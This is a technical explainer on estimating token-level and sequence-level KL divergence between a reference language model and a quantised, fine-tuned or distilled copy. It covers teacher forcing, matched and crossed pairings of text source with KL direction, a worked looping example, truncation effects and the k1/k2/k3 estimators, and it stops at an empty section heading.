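# Token-level and sequence-level KL divergence under teacher forcing: how to estimate them and what each misses

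## Autoregressive models, teacher forcing and KL divergence

An autoregressive language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model uses the text so far to give every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Many models in use are altered copies of other models. The standard measure of how far a copy has moved from the original is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951 for comparing probability distributions. It can compare the two models' predictions for the next token or their distributions over whole texts. Comparing next-token predictions on stored text takes much less computation. By the chain rule, the expected sum of the token-level divergences equals the sequence-level divergence, provided the text is sampled from the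 model whose probabilities weight the average in the KL divergence.

Many practitioners make such measurements. Engineers who quantise models (store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory) often use next-token KL against the full-precision original as a substitute for benchmarks that needs less compute. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tests this practice on 69 quantised versions of two models, and *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models* (2026) makes the same comparison for protein models. People who fine-tune a model (train it further on new data) can add a KL penalty to the training loss to keep the result near its starting point, as *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) describes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a similar penalty to keep the model from over-optimising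 its reward at the expense of fluent text. In distillation, where a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", the divergence is often the training loss itself. Companies that serve models, and their customers, also want to know whether the model behind an interface is the advertised one. *DiFR* (2025) describes a check that replays a provider's outputs through a trusted reference copy, though its score is related to KL rather than KL itself.

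Write P for the reference model, the one taken as the standard, and Q for the changed model.

### The probability of a whole sequence

Let x be a prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ the tokens of a response. The context at position t, cₜ for short, consists of the prompt and every response token before position t. The probability of the response y is the product of the next-token probabilities along the way:

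P(y | x) = P(y₁ | c₁) × P(y₂ | c₂) × … × P(yₙ | cₙ)

The probability of a reply is exactly the product of the probabilities the model gives each token, conditional on the tokens before it. If a reply has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36.

The last token, yₙ, is an end-of-sequence token. Generation stops when the model draws it or when the response reaches a length limit set by the operator. Without this token, the product would only give the probability that a response *begins* with certain words, and those probabilities overlap because every response that begins "Paris is large" also begins "Paris". The end token gives each finite string its own probability and makes the model a proper distribution over strings of all lengths. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025)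 uses this setup. All responses can be given a common length by having both models repeat the end token with probability one until some fixed position H. This padding doesn't affect any comparison between P and Q, since they are identical there.

Comparing P and Q token by token requires that both split text into the same tokens. A quantised copy has the same vocabulary as its original. Distillation doesn't guarantee a shared vocabulary, so *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) takes each teacher and student from the same model family. Sampling settings also count as part of the model. Temperature, a number that sharpens or flattens the next-token distribution before sampling, changes which responses are likely, so the same weights at temperature 0.5 and at temperature 1 count as two different models here.

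### KL divergence

For two distributions over the same outcomes z, the KL divergence is

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(z) · log( P(z) / Q(z) )

with the sum running over all outcomes. The log ratio measures how strongly an outcome points to P rather than Q as its source, and the divergence averages this over outcomes drawn from P. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Single terms of the sum can be negative, but the total never is, and it equals zero only when the two distributions coincide.

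Suppose a prompt calls for a yes-or-no answer. P gives "yes" probability 0.9 and "no" probability 0.1. Q has become surer of itself and gives 0.99 and 0.01. Then

KL(P||Q) = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.01) = −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.144 nats

KL(Q||P) = 0.99 · log(0.99/0.9) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.1) = 0.094 − 0.023 = 0.071 nats

The two divergences differ by a factor of two because they weight the same change differently. Q has cut the probability of "no" tenfold, and KL(P||Q) weights that cut by 0.1, the probability of "no" under P, while KL(Q||P) weights it by 0.01, the probability under Q. As Q's probability for "no" falls towards zero, KL(P||Q) grows without limit, whereas KL(Q||P) levels off at log(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats. The forward divergence, KL(P||Q), therefore rises sharply when the changed model stops doing something the reference model did, while the reverse divergence, KL(Q||P),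 rises sharply when the changed model starts doing something the reference model almost never did.

Because KL divergence has no upper bound, a KL value is also hard to interpret on its own. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) argue in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* that its size means little without some sense of the vocabulary and the shape of the distributions, and they prefer to also report the percentage of probability that the distributions share.

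The definition applies to language models in two ways. Per-token KL compares P(· | c) with Q(· | c) for one context c, where the outcomes are the tokens of the vocabulary. Sequence-level KL compares the two models' distributions over complete responses to one prompt. With many prompts, people usually report the average over them.

### Teacher forcing and free-running generation

A per-token KL needs a context. Under teacher forcing, the evaluator feeds the model a fixed text as context and records the next-token distribution at every position, without using any text the model generates. The name comes from the training of recurrent neural networks, an older kind of sequence model; *Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) traces it to Williams and Zipser in 1989. During that training, the network receives the true previous token at each step instead of its own guess. Measurement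 uses the same procedure without the training. Its advantage is that if P and Q process the same text, their contexts match at every position, so any difference between their predictions comes from the models.

In free-running generation, which is how people use language models, the model samples a token, appends it to the context, and repeats. Two models given the same prompt will sooner or later pick different tokens, and after that they are continuing different texts. A small early error can compound because it stays in the context for every later token. Lamb and colleagues compared the internal states of a speech-synthesis network under teacher forcing and in free-running generation, and found that by step 500 they occupied clearly separate regions.

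A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, can process existing text faster than it can generate new text. Its prediction at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so when the text already exists, the hardware can compute all positions in one parallel pass and use each weight it loads from memory for many tokens. During generation, token 51 cannot enter the computation until the model has produced it. Each new token therefore requires loading all the weights again and reading the stored intermediate results for the text so far. *Decode-Branch Transformers* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2026) explains that the time is mostly spent moving data rather than doing arithmetic.

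*Write Back the Δ* (2026) reports timings for a complete request. The base model processed the whole prompt in one parallel pass in 69.4 milliseconds, then needed 32.67 milliseconds for each token it generated, so the prompt took about as long as two new tokens. A variant that must process the prompt sequentially took 35.4 seconds to do so, about 510 times as long. Serving many requests together narrows the gap between parallel and sequential processing, because each load of the weights is then shared by several users, but they still have to wait for each token.

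Another advantage of stored text is that it can be reused. One can compute P's predictions on it once, save them, and compare every later version of Q with the saved copy. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, tested such reuse in distillation. With stored teacher text and saved teacher predictions, their student reached 38–40% accuracy on a mathematics benchmark within 15,000–20,000 teraFLOPs of computing. Training on text that the student generated afresh needed substantially more computing to reach the same accuracy, but it produced better students for the same number of training steps.

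### The chain rule

Sequence-level KL looks like a quite different object from per-token KL, but the product formula links them in a few lines. Start from the definition, with E standing for the average over responses y drawn from P:

KL(P||Q) = E[ log( P(y | x) / Q(y | x) ) ]

Both probabilities are products over positions, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so

KL(P||Q) = E[ Σₜ log( P(yₜ | cₜ) / Q(yₜ | cₜ) ) ]

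Now take one position at a time and do the averaging in two stages. First hold the context cₜ fixed and average over the next token yₜ, which comes from P(· | cₜ). By definition that inner average is the per-token KL in context cₜ. Then average over the contexts:

KL(P||Q) = Σₜ E[ KL( P(· | cₜ) || Q(· | cₜ) ) ], with each context cₜ drawn from P

The sequence-level KL(P||Q) is the expected sum of the per-token KLs along a response sampled from P. Piskorz and colleagues set out this derivation line by line, and *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) states the result for responses of random length. Swapping P and Q throughout gives the corresponding rule for KL(Q||P), with contexts sampled from Q.

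Adding a second step to the yes-or-no example illustrates the chain rule. Suppose both models always stop after "yes". After "no", P stops or adds an explanation with probability 0.5 each, while Q stops with probability 0.1 and adds an explanation with probability 0.9. The explanation is one fixed token that ends the reply. The per-token KL is 0.144 nats at the first position, zero after "yes", and 0.511 nats after "no". P generates "no" with probability 0.1, so the chain rule gives a sequence-level KL of 0.144 + 0.1 × 0.511, or about 0.196 nats. The three possible replies have probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 under P and 0.99, 0.001 and 0.009 under Q, and computing the KL directly from these gives the same result.

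The rule applies to sums. If every response is padded to the same length H, the average per position is the sequence-level KL divided by H, so reporting it loses no information. Many implementations instead divide each response's sum by that response's own length before averaging, which gives every response equal weight regardless of length. Piskorz and colleagues, whose own training loss used this kind of averaging, point out that the result is generally not a constant multiple of the sequence-level KL.

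### The average over contexts

The difficult part of the chain rule is that the prefixes are drawn from P. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) observes that a sequence-level KL "hides an expectation" over generated sequences, and the compact notation KL(P||Q) makes this easy to forget. In the small example, the large divergence after "no" has a weight of 0.1 because P assigns "no" a probability of 0.1. If the first token were drawn from Q instead, the weight would be 0.01 and the total would be 0.150 nats, although neither model's predictions in any context would have changed.

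The KL divergence at a single context is easy to compute exactly, because the sum has one term for each token in the vocabulary. Modern hardware can easily handle even the 151,936-token vocabulary that Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) use in a distillation experiment in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*. An exact average over contexts is infeasible because there are too many of them. With that vocabulary there are about 10⁵¹⁸ sequences of a hundred tokens, and the average would need both models' predictions for every prefix of those sequences that P could produce. Real responses often run to thousands of tokens, and the formal definition sets no maximum length, so the sum over responses has infinitely many terms.

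An efficient algorithm for computing sequence-level KL divergence exactly seems unlikely for transformers. Such algorithms do exist for some very simple models, such as deterministic finite-state automata. These have a limited number of internal states, so an algorithm can group all the contexts that lead to the same state and process them once. A transformer's predictions can depend on every detail of the text so far, so there is no obvious way to group contexts. Amini and colleagues note that the problem is already hard for non-deterministic finite-state models, which are much simpler than transformers, and they expect no efficient exact algorithm for neural language models.

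In practice, people estimate KL(P||Q) by sampling responses from P, running each one through both models under teacher forcing, summing the terms at each position, and averaging the sums across responses. There are several estimators for the term at each position. Because the responses are sampled from P, each context appears about as often as P would produce it. Responses from Q or text from a human corpus contain different contexts in different proportions, so the same calculation will not in general converge to KL(P||Q).

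## Deciding which divergence to measure

Teacher forcing does not by itself bias a KL measurement. If P generates a response and an evaluator feeds it back to P, the next-token distributions are the same as during generation, apart from small numerical differences. Q's distributions on the same text are the ones Q would sample from if it reached those contexts. Each per-token KL is therefore correct for its context, and the choice of text only determines which contexts enter the average and how often.

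A teacher-forced score depends on two separate choices, a text source R and a direction for the per-token KL:

score = E[ Σₜ D(cₜ) ], with each context cₜ taken from text that R produced

Here D(c) is either the forward KL, KL(P(· | c) || Q(· | c)), or the reverse KL, KL(Q(· | c) || P(· | c)). *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* points out that the text source can't be chosen separately for a sequence-level KL, because the direction of the KL determines it.

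### Matched and crossed pairings

For each combination, the summed score estimates the following:

| Text source | Forward KL at each position | Reverse KL at each position |
|---|---|---|
| P | Forward sequence-level KL (matched) | In general, neither sequence-level KL (crossed) |
| Q | In general, neither sequence-level KL (crossed) | Reverse sequence-level KL (matched) |
| A third source, such as a human corpus | In general, neither | In general, neither |

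The two matched entries give the chain rule for forward and reverse KL. Piskorz and colleagues note that the crossed pairings do not in general equal either sequence-level KL. The crossed pairings mix two distributions within one response. With P text and reverse KL, the context comes from P, but Q weights the average over next tokens. Neither model generates responses that way, so the averages at successive positions don't combine into an average over either model's responses. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless treat all four combinations of model text and KL direction as legitimate training objectives.

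A crossed score is still informative because, like a matched score, it is zero only if P and Q have the same distribution over responses. If the models agree in every context that P can reach, they give the same probability to every response P can produce. Those probabilities sum to one, so Q has no probability left for any other response. A score computed on a third corpus can be zero even when the distributions differ, since two models can agree throughout Wikipedia and disagree in contexts that arise only in their own responses.

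People sometimes accidentally pair a KL direction with the wrong source of text. Tang and Munos examined the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, where the text comes from the model being trained. They found that differentiating a popular low-variance estimate of the penalty gives, at each position, the gradient of the KL with its arguments swapped. On such text, the result is not even a partial gradient of any sequence-level divergence.

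Recent work on quantisation uses both matched pairings and third corpora. *QDA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a matched pairing, averaging the forward KL over the positions in reasoning traces that the original model generated for prompts in mathematics, science, code, writing and planning. Nikolić and colleagues computed their headline score on 512-token windows of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. *REAL-Q* (2026) also reports KL on a version of WikiText, and *BiLoCo* (2026) reports forward KL on 200 samples from FineWeb, a collection of web pages.

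A third corpus can be good enough for ranking models. Nikolić and colleagues also scored their quantised models on the responses in an instruction dataset. Across all the quantised versions of one model, the correlation with benchmark results was −0.72 for the WikiText score and −0.73 for the response score. However, a WikiText score cannot be used to estimate either sequence-level KL.

The choice of direction matters less as the models get closer. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* proves that for nearly identical models, the forward and reverse KL have the same gradient to first order on any fixed text source. But the models have to be close on rare tokens too. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the absolute change is small, but the token becomes a hundred times as likely, which can make the four scores differ widely.

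### A worked example with loops

Language models sometimes fall into loops, repeating the same passage until they reach the length limit. Suppose that in ordinary text P enters a loop with probability 0.0001 per step and Q with probability 0.01. Once in a loop, P leaves with probability 0.5 per step and Q with probability 0.01. The models assign the same probabilities to everything else, and the context always shows whether the text is looping. The per-token KL then comes only from the differences in how likely P and Q are to enter or leave a loop.

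In ordinary text:

forward: 0.0001 · log(0.0001/0.01) + 0.9999 · log(0.9999/0.99) = 0.00949 nats

reverse: 0.01 · log(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 · log(0.99/0.9999) = 0.0362 nats

In a loop:

forward: 0.5 · log(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.99) = 1.614 nats

reverse: 0.01 · log(0.01/0.5) + 0.99 · log(0.99/0.5) = 0.637 nats

These four numbers stay the same whatever the text source. The text source only determines how many steps fall into each state. Let a be a model's probability of entering a loop, b its probability of leaving one, and uₜ the probability that its text is in a loop at step t. Starting from an ordinary context, u₁ = 0, and

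uₜ₊₁ = (1 − uₜ) · a + uₜ · (1 − b)

which has the solution

uₜ = a/(a + b) · (1 − (1 − a − b)ᵗ⁻¹)

Adding up uₜ over 100 steps gives 0.0196 expected loop steps for P and 28.3 for Q. P therefore spends 0.02% of its steps in loops and Q spends 28%. Multiplying the steps in each state by the per-token KL in that state gives the four scores:

| Text and direction | Ordinary steps | Loop steps | Total (nats) |
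|---|---|---|---|
| P text, forward | 99.98 × 0.00949 = 0.949 | 0.0196 × 1.614 = 0.032 | 0.98 |
| P text, reverse | 99.98 × 0.0362 = 3.619 | 0.0196 × 0.637 = 0.012 | 3.63 |
| Q text, reverse | 71.68 × 0.0362 = 2.595 | 28.32 × 0.637 = 18.04 | 20.6 |
| Q text, forward | 71.68 × 0.00949 = 0.680 | 28.32 × 1.614 = 45.71 | 46.4 |

The forward sequence-level KL is 0.98 nats and the reverse is 20.6 nats. Both are correct, but they measure different things. A response from P gives little evidence about which model produced it, because Q also produces loop-free text quite often, but a response from Q that loops for fifty steps is very strong evidence for Q. The crossed scores, 3.63 and 46.4, equal neither sequence-level KL. Measuring reverse KL on P's text and reporting it as KL(Q||P) would understate that divergence by a factor of almost six.

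The P-text scores also barely measure how badly Q gets stuck. Suppose we raise Q's probability of leaving a loop from 0.01 to P's value of 0.5, changing nothing else. Q now spends about 2% of its steps in loops instead of 28%, and the reverse score on Q's own text falls from 20.6 to 3.55 nats. The forward score on P's text falls only from 0.98 to 0.95. On a human corpus with no loops, the scores are 0.95 forward and 3.62 reverse before and after the change.

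The forward score on P's text is 0.0098 nats per token, which would look excellent in a table of quantised models. By comparison, the method in *BiLoCo* has mean per-token KLs between 0.048 and 0.091 for the three models it covers at two storage budgets.

Real models show the same pattern, with less extreme numbers. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a small model looped in 30% of its responses to competition mathematics problems at low temperature, compared with 4% for its larger teacher model. When they gave the teacher one of the student's responses, cut off just before its final loop, the teacher continued it without looping. Not every change to a model increases looping. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) reports that pruning experts (deleting some of the sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts model)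 raised the share of problems that ended in a loop by 36.7 percentage points, while going from 4-bit to 2-bit weights without pruning added no loops.

### Reweighting text from the wrong source

In principle, an evaluator who has only P's text can use importance sampling to estimate an average over Q's contexts. This method multiplies the per-token KL in each context by Q(c | x)/P(c | x), the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the whole response up to that point. The weighted average has the right expected value as long as P gives nonzero probability to every context that Q can reach.

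The loop example shows why this rarely works for long responses. If a response enters a loop at the first step and stays there for 20 more, entering contributes a factor of 0.01/0.0001 = 100 to the weight and each further step contributes 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so the weight reaches about 86 million. P produces such a response about once in ten billion attempts. Any realistic sample from P will contain none of them, so the reweighted estimate will be far too low, with no visible warning. *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy* (2026) describes this problem in general terms. The ratios have no upper bound, so a few tokens that were unlikely under the text source can dominate the estimate.

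Reinforcement-learning systems often use a milder correction, which weights each token by its own probability ratio and ignores the ratios of earlier tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), for example, applies such a ratio to its KL penalty because an older version of the model generated the text. The ratio corrects for the choice of the next token in a given context, but the contexts still come from the older version. The corrected penalty is therefore a per-token KL averaged over the older version's text. If the two versions are close, averaging over the current version's text may give a similar result. When comparing a reference model with a heavily changed one, generating new text is safer.

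### Fixed prompts and generated prompts

All the scores so far compare replies to given prompts. A language model can also assign a probability to the prompt itself, and the divergence over prompts and replies together has an extra term:

KL(P(x, y) || Q(x, y)) = KL(P(x) || Q(x)) + E[ KL(P(y | x) || Q(y | x)) ], with prompts x drawn from P

The extra term is Σₓ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)). Suppose 20% of P's unprompted texts and 80% of Q's begin as computer code, and the two models are otherwise identical. Then the KL between their replies is zero for every prompt, but the unconditional KL is 0.2 · log(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 · log(0.8/0.2), or 0.83 nats.

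A chatbot's prompts come from users. If the distribution of prompts is the same whichever model answers, the extra term is zero, and the conditional KL averaged over those prompts is the whole divergence. The term is positive if the changed model attracts different requests, as a model with better coding skills might. An estimate from a fixed set of prompts misses that shift.

A related mistake is to include the prompt's tokens in the sum. The total then mixes the KL between the models' responses, conditional on the prompt, with a score on text that users wrote and neither model generated. Nikolić and colleagues avoid this by measuring only the response positions.

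Conversations need more care because users' later messages depend on earlier replies. If users respond to a given conversation history in the same way whichever model they are talking to, the probabilities of their messages cancel in the log ratio, and only model-generated tokens contribute to the sum. But the conversations must have taken place with the model that serves as the text source. If an evaluator takes user messages from conversations with Q and has P generate the replies between them, a user may correct a mistake that P never made, and the resulting contexts follow neither model's distribution. Similarly, an agent's tool results should come from running its own commands.

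### Sums and averages

Most published scores are per-token averages. One way to compute them is pooling, which divides the sum over all tokens in the batch by the number of tokens. Another is to average within each response first, and then across responses. The two methods give different results when responses vary in length. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement-learning problems, describes both for training losses.

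Suppose half of P's responses have 10 tokens and a summed KL of 1 nat, and the other half have 1,000 tokens and a summed KL of 10 nats. The sequence-level KL is the average of these sums, 5.5 nats. Pooling all the tokens gives 11/1,010, or 0.0109 nats per token. Averaging within each response first gives (0.1 + 0.01)/2, or 0.055 nats per token, about five times as much.

Only the pooled average can be converted back to the sequence-level KL using the mean length alone. Multiplying the pooled average of 0.0109 by the mean length of 505 tokens gives 5.5 nats again, whereas multiplying the average of the within-response averages, 0.055, gives 27.8. Li and colleagues average over all generated positions together, so their mean trace length would be enough to recover a sequence-level figure. Recovering one from within-response averages requires the individual lengths and scores.

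There are good reasons to average within responses when training a model. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) points out that a penalty on the sum grows with response length and so pushes the model towards short outputs. *Harness Policy Distillation* (2026) divides by length to put documents, final replies and tool calls on a common scale, but this also weights each sequence by the inverse of its length. When measuring drift, though, giving a 10-token reply the same weight as a 1,000-token reply can hide a problem that occurs only in long replies, or exaggerate one that occurs only in short ones.

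On P's text, the pooled average ranks changed models exactly as the sequence-level KL does, because the mean length is the same for all of them. The rankings can differ on Q's text, where each changed model has its own mean length. For example, a model that adds hundreds of tokens of predictable filler can lower its average per token while its sequence-level KL stays the same or rises. Reporting the summed KL and the mean length alongside the average avoids this problem.

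### Cutting responses short

Evaluators often limit the number of tokens per response to save time. Cutting every response after m tokens gives the exact KL between the two models' distributions over the first m tokens. This never exceeds the KL over full responses, because the removed terms are themselves KL divergences, which are never negative. Equivalently, the cut treats all responses with the same first m tokens as a single outcome, and merging outcomes never increases a KL divergence. Li and colleagues use the same fact when they merge rare tokens into one group.

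The share of the score that the cut removes depends on the text. In the loop example, the first 10 of the 100 steps contain about 10% of the forward score on P's text (0.097 of 0.98 nats) but only 3% of the reverse score on Q's text (0.62 of 20.6 nats), because Q has rarely fallen into a loop by then. Multiplying the 10-step score by ten would give about the right value for P's text but less than a third of the true value for Q's. Li and colleagues note that failures such as loops tend to appear late in long answers, so they also have a few promising quantised models generate complete answers.

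Results from training are consistent with this. Zhao and colleagues found that students gained an average of 1.8 percentage points of accuracy from training on their own text over all comparisons, but 3.55 points in the runs that used responses of up to 4,096 tokens rather than 128. We would expect this if the two models' contexts drift further apart in longer responses, though accuracy after training is only indirect evidence about KL.

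Cutting off the end of a sequence can only lower the summed KL, but it can raise or lower the average per token, because later positions may have higher or lower KLs than earlier ones. Cuts at the front don't follow this rule even for the sum. Splitting a long article into separate 512-token windows removes earlier context from most predictions, and the two models may disagree more or less without it. If the product stops every response at 2,000 tokens, cutting there introduces no approximation, because users never see anything longer.

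### Temperature, top-p and infinite divergences

Decoding rules count as part of the model, so they also change the divergence we measure. Besides temperature, the most common rule is top-p sampling. As *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) explains, top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches p and discards the rest. The sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

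Suppose a context has three possible next tokens. P gives them probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and Q gives them 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15. The KL is 0.11 nats in both directions. With top-p at 0.9, P keeps the first and second tokens, while Q keeps the first and third. Each model can now produce a token that the other can't, so the KL is infinite in both directions. A single such context makes the sequence-level KL infinite too, if it has a positive probability of occurring.

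Lowering the temperature to 0.5 instead reduces the KL here to 0.066 nats. As the temperature approaches zero, so does the KL, because both models end up always choosing the first token. If their most probable tokens differed, the KL would grow without limit. The order in which the sampler applies temperature and top-p also matters. If it applies a temperature of 0.5 first, the first token has a probability of 0.96, top-p keeps only that token in both models, and the KL is zero. If it applies top-p first, the KL is still infinite.

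Some mismatches come from applying a decoding rule to only one of the two distributions. Let P′ be P with top-p sampling. KL(P||P′) is infinite whenever the rule discards a token, while KL(P′||P) is finite, as *A Mathematical Theory of Top-k Sparse Attention via Total Variation Distance* (2025) notes for truncated distributions in general. In a single context, KL(P′||P) equals log(1/m), where m is the total probability of the tokens the rule keeps. With top-p at 0.9, this can be as high as 0.105 nats. A model compared with itself can therefore score worse than every quantised model in the *BiLoCo* table if the evaluator applies top-p to only one copy.

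This mistake is easy to make with serving software. By default, vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, returns log-probabilities computed before temperature, top-p and similar adjustments. An evaluator who samples with top-p and uses these values is scoring text drawn from one distribution with log-probabilities from another. The `--logprobs-mode` setting can make vLLM return the adjusted values instead.

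*Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the same distinction between the distribution that truncated sampling produces and the one the evaluator scores with. The gap between them widens with length. If top-p keeps 95% of the probability at every position, then after 100 tokens the responses it can still produce have a combined probability of 0.6% under the untruncated model. Strictly speaking, text sampled with top-p therefore comes from a third distribution, distinct from the raw distributions of P and Q.

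Piskorz and colleagues avoid the mismatch by scoring each model at the same temperature it generates with, 0.5 for the teacher and 1 for the student. In a separate test, they swapped the generation temperatures and left the scoring unchanged. For students trained with reverse KL on the teacher's text, accuracy on medical questions rose from 5.7% to 27.0% at the lower of two learning rates. Repeated runs varied widely, but the test suggests that the sampling settings used to generate the text can matter a good deal even when the scoring formula stays the same.

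There are two common ways to keep the KL finite. *Stale but Stable* (2026) turns truncation off when sampling, so text and scores both use the full vocabulary. *DeepSeek-V3.2* records which tokens the sampler kept at each position and applies the same restriction to the other model. This works well for stable training, which is its purpose, but it has a drawback for measuring drift, because imposing P's restriction on Q hides cases where Q's own top-p rule would discard a token that P uses.

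Evaluators who want to compare the models with their own truncation rules applied can use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *TV-Regulated OPD* (2026) points out that this distance stays between 0 and 1 even when one model excludes tokens that the other allows. In the three-token example, applying top-p raises it from 0.10 to 0.16, while the KL goes from 0.11 to infinity.

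### Which choice suits which question

Forward KL on P's text is the natural choice for checking whether a changed model still covers what the reference model, P, does. It also works well for comparing dozens of quantised versions of one model, because P's responses and predictions can be reused for every version.

The measurement should use reverse KL on Q's text if the concern is that the changed model does something new, such as looping, switching languages or producing content that the reference model almost never would. This takes more compute because each version of Q has to generate its own responses. In the loop example, it raised the measured divergence from 0.98 to 20.6 nats, so the extra compute is usually worthwhile for pruned or heavily fine-tuned models.

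Forward KL on Q's text is useful for diagnosis. It compares the models in the contexts Q reaches and gives most weight to the tokens P prefers there, so high values mark the places where P would have continued differently. Zhao and colleagues liken training on this pairing to DAgger, a robotics method in which a learner acts and an expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reaches. In the loop example, the score of 46.4 nats comes almost entirely from contexts in which P would soon have escaped the loop. The score is a sensitive signal of that kind of failure, but it is not a sequence-level KL and should not be reported as one.

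A human corpus is a reasonable choice for a quick regression test, or when the models will mainly process human text, for instance to score or classify documents. In the second case, the corpus supplies the contexts that matter, and a sequence-level KL over generated text would be irrelevant.

A customer checking a served model against a local copy of the reference usually has only the provider's responses, which are sampled from Q. If the provider also returns log-probabilities for the sampled tokens, the customer can estimate the reverse KL after checking that those values reflect the same temperature and truncation as the text. To estimate the forward KL, the customer has to send P's responses through the provider's system and get log-probabilities back for them. vLLM can return log-probabilities for prompt tokens, but a provider may not offer this.

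## Computing the divergence at each position

After choosing the text and the direction of the KL, the evaluator estimates or calculates the divergence at each position. The simplest estimators use only the probabilities that P and Q gave the next token in the text, while the exact calculation uses their probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. The formulas here are for forward KL on responses sampled from P. For reverse KL on responses sampled from Q, P and Q are swapped.

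### Estimators based on the sampled token

Let y be the token sampled from P in context c, and let r = log( P(y | c) / Q(y | c) ) be its log-ratio. Three estimators, usually called k1, k2 and k3, go back to a blog post by Schulman (2020), *Approximating KL Divergence*:

k1 = r

k2 = r²/2

k3 = r + Q(y | c)/P(y | c) − 1

The sampled log-ratio, k1, is unbiased because KL is defined as the average log-ratio under P. The code in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* computes it for a whole response by summing each model's log-probabilities for the sampled tokens and subtracting one total from the other. Individual values are often negative, and so is the average over a small sample if the models are close.

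The k2 estimator, half the squared log-ratio, is never negative, but it is biased. Schulman used it in his own code and still called it a good estimator. It works because its average is close to the true KL when the two distributions are very similar.

k3 is both unbiased and non-negative. The added term, Q/P − 1, averages zero under P, because P × Q/P is just Q, which sums to one over the vocabulary. The total can't be negative because log x never exceeds x − 1. The added term also tends to offset the noise in k1, since Q/P is small when the log-ratio is large and vice versa.

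In the yes-or-no example, with P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.99, 0.01), the estimators compare as follows, in nats:

| Estimator | Value after "yes" | Value after "no" | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.095 | 2.303 | 0.144 | 0.72 |
| k2 | 0.005 | 2.651 | 0.269 | 0.79 |
| k3 | 0.005 | 1.403 | 0.144 | 0.42 |
| Exact sum over the vocabulary | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0 |

k2 is a poor choice here. It is noisier than k1, and its mean is almost twice the true value because a tenfold change in the probability of "no" is far too large for the approximation.

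The estimators compare differently when the models are nearly identical. Suppose Q gives 0.901 and 0.099 instead. The KL is then 0.0000056 nats, and the mean of k2 is within 0.3% of it. The standard deviation of k1 is about 600 times the KL, while that of k3 is only 2.7 times the KL. For a standard error of 10% of the KL, an evaluator would need about 36 million sampled tokens with k1 and about 700 with k3.

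However, k3 can also be noisier than k1. When the original example is reversed and tokens are sampled from Q, the answer "no" comes up only 1% of the time, but when it does, the ratio P/Q is 10 and k3 is 6.7 nats. The standard deviation of k3 is 0.67, compared with 0.24 for k1 and a true KL of 0.071. Amini and colleagues give a formula that explains the difference. Multiplying the added term by any constant α leaves the estimator unbiased, and the α that minimizes the variance is the sum of the forward and reverse KLs divided by the variance of the probability ratio. This best α is 2.4 in the forward direction and 0.26 in the reverse direction. k3 always uses α = 1, which gives a lower variance than k1 only if the best α is above 0.5. In general, k3 is risky when the other model gives much more probability to tokens that the sampled model rarely produces.

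All three formulas also require the scored tokens to come from the right model. According to the documentation for *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a function in PyTorch's reinforcement-learning library, k3 on tokens from any other source is still non-negative but no longer estimates either KL. If a human corpus answers "no" half the time in this context, k1 averages 1.10 nats and k3 averages 0.70, although the KL is still 0.144. If the corpus always answers "yes", k1 averages −0.095, however large the sample.

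An evaluator can still use a human corpus for the contexts alone by sampling a token from P at each position, scoring it, and then discarding it. To estimate forward KL on text generated by Q, Zhang and Ba (*EMA Policy Gradient*, 2026) multiply each log-ratio by P/Q because the tokens come from Q rather than P. This correction is noisy and gives a standard deviation of 2.3 nats in the example.

### Summing over the whole vocabulary

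The exact per-token estimator applies the definition of KL at each position, summing over every token in the vocabulary. Amini and colleagues call it Rao-Blackwellized, after a statistical technique that replaces a random quantity with its conditional average, in this case the average over the next token given the context. The result has no sampling noise for that context, is never negative, and works for either direction of KL on text from any source. The total still varies between responses because their contexts differ.

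The sum adds little computation. As Amini and colleagues point out, the models already compute a score for every token in the vocabulary at each position, and producing those scores takes more work than the sum. Memory is a bigger problem. With the 151,936-token vocabulary mentioned earlier, one distribution in 32-bit precision takes about 0.6 megabytes, so saving P's predictions for a million positions takes about 600 gigabytes. Saving the values k1 needs for the same positions takes 4 megabytes. If both models fit in memory at once, the evaluator can avoid the storage by computing the sum for a few positions at a time and keeping only the results.

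Computing both estimators also helps check the set-up. The difference between k1 and the exact sum averages zero if the tokens were sampled from the distribution used for scoring. A clear gap between the two averages suggests a mismatch, such as text sampled with top-p but scored without it.

### The GPT-2 experiment

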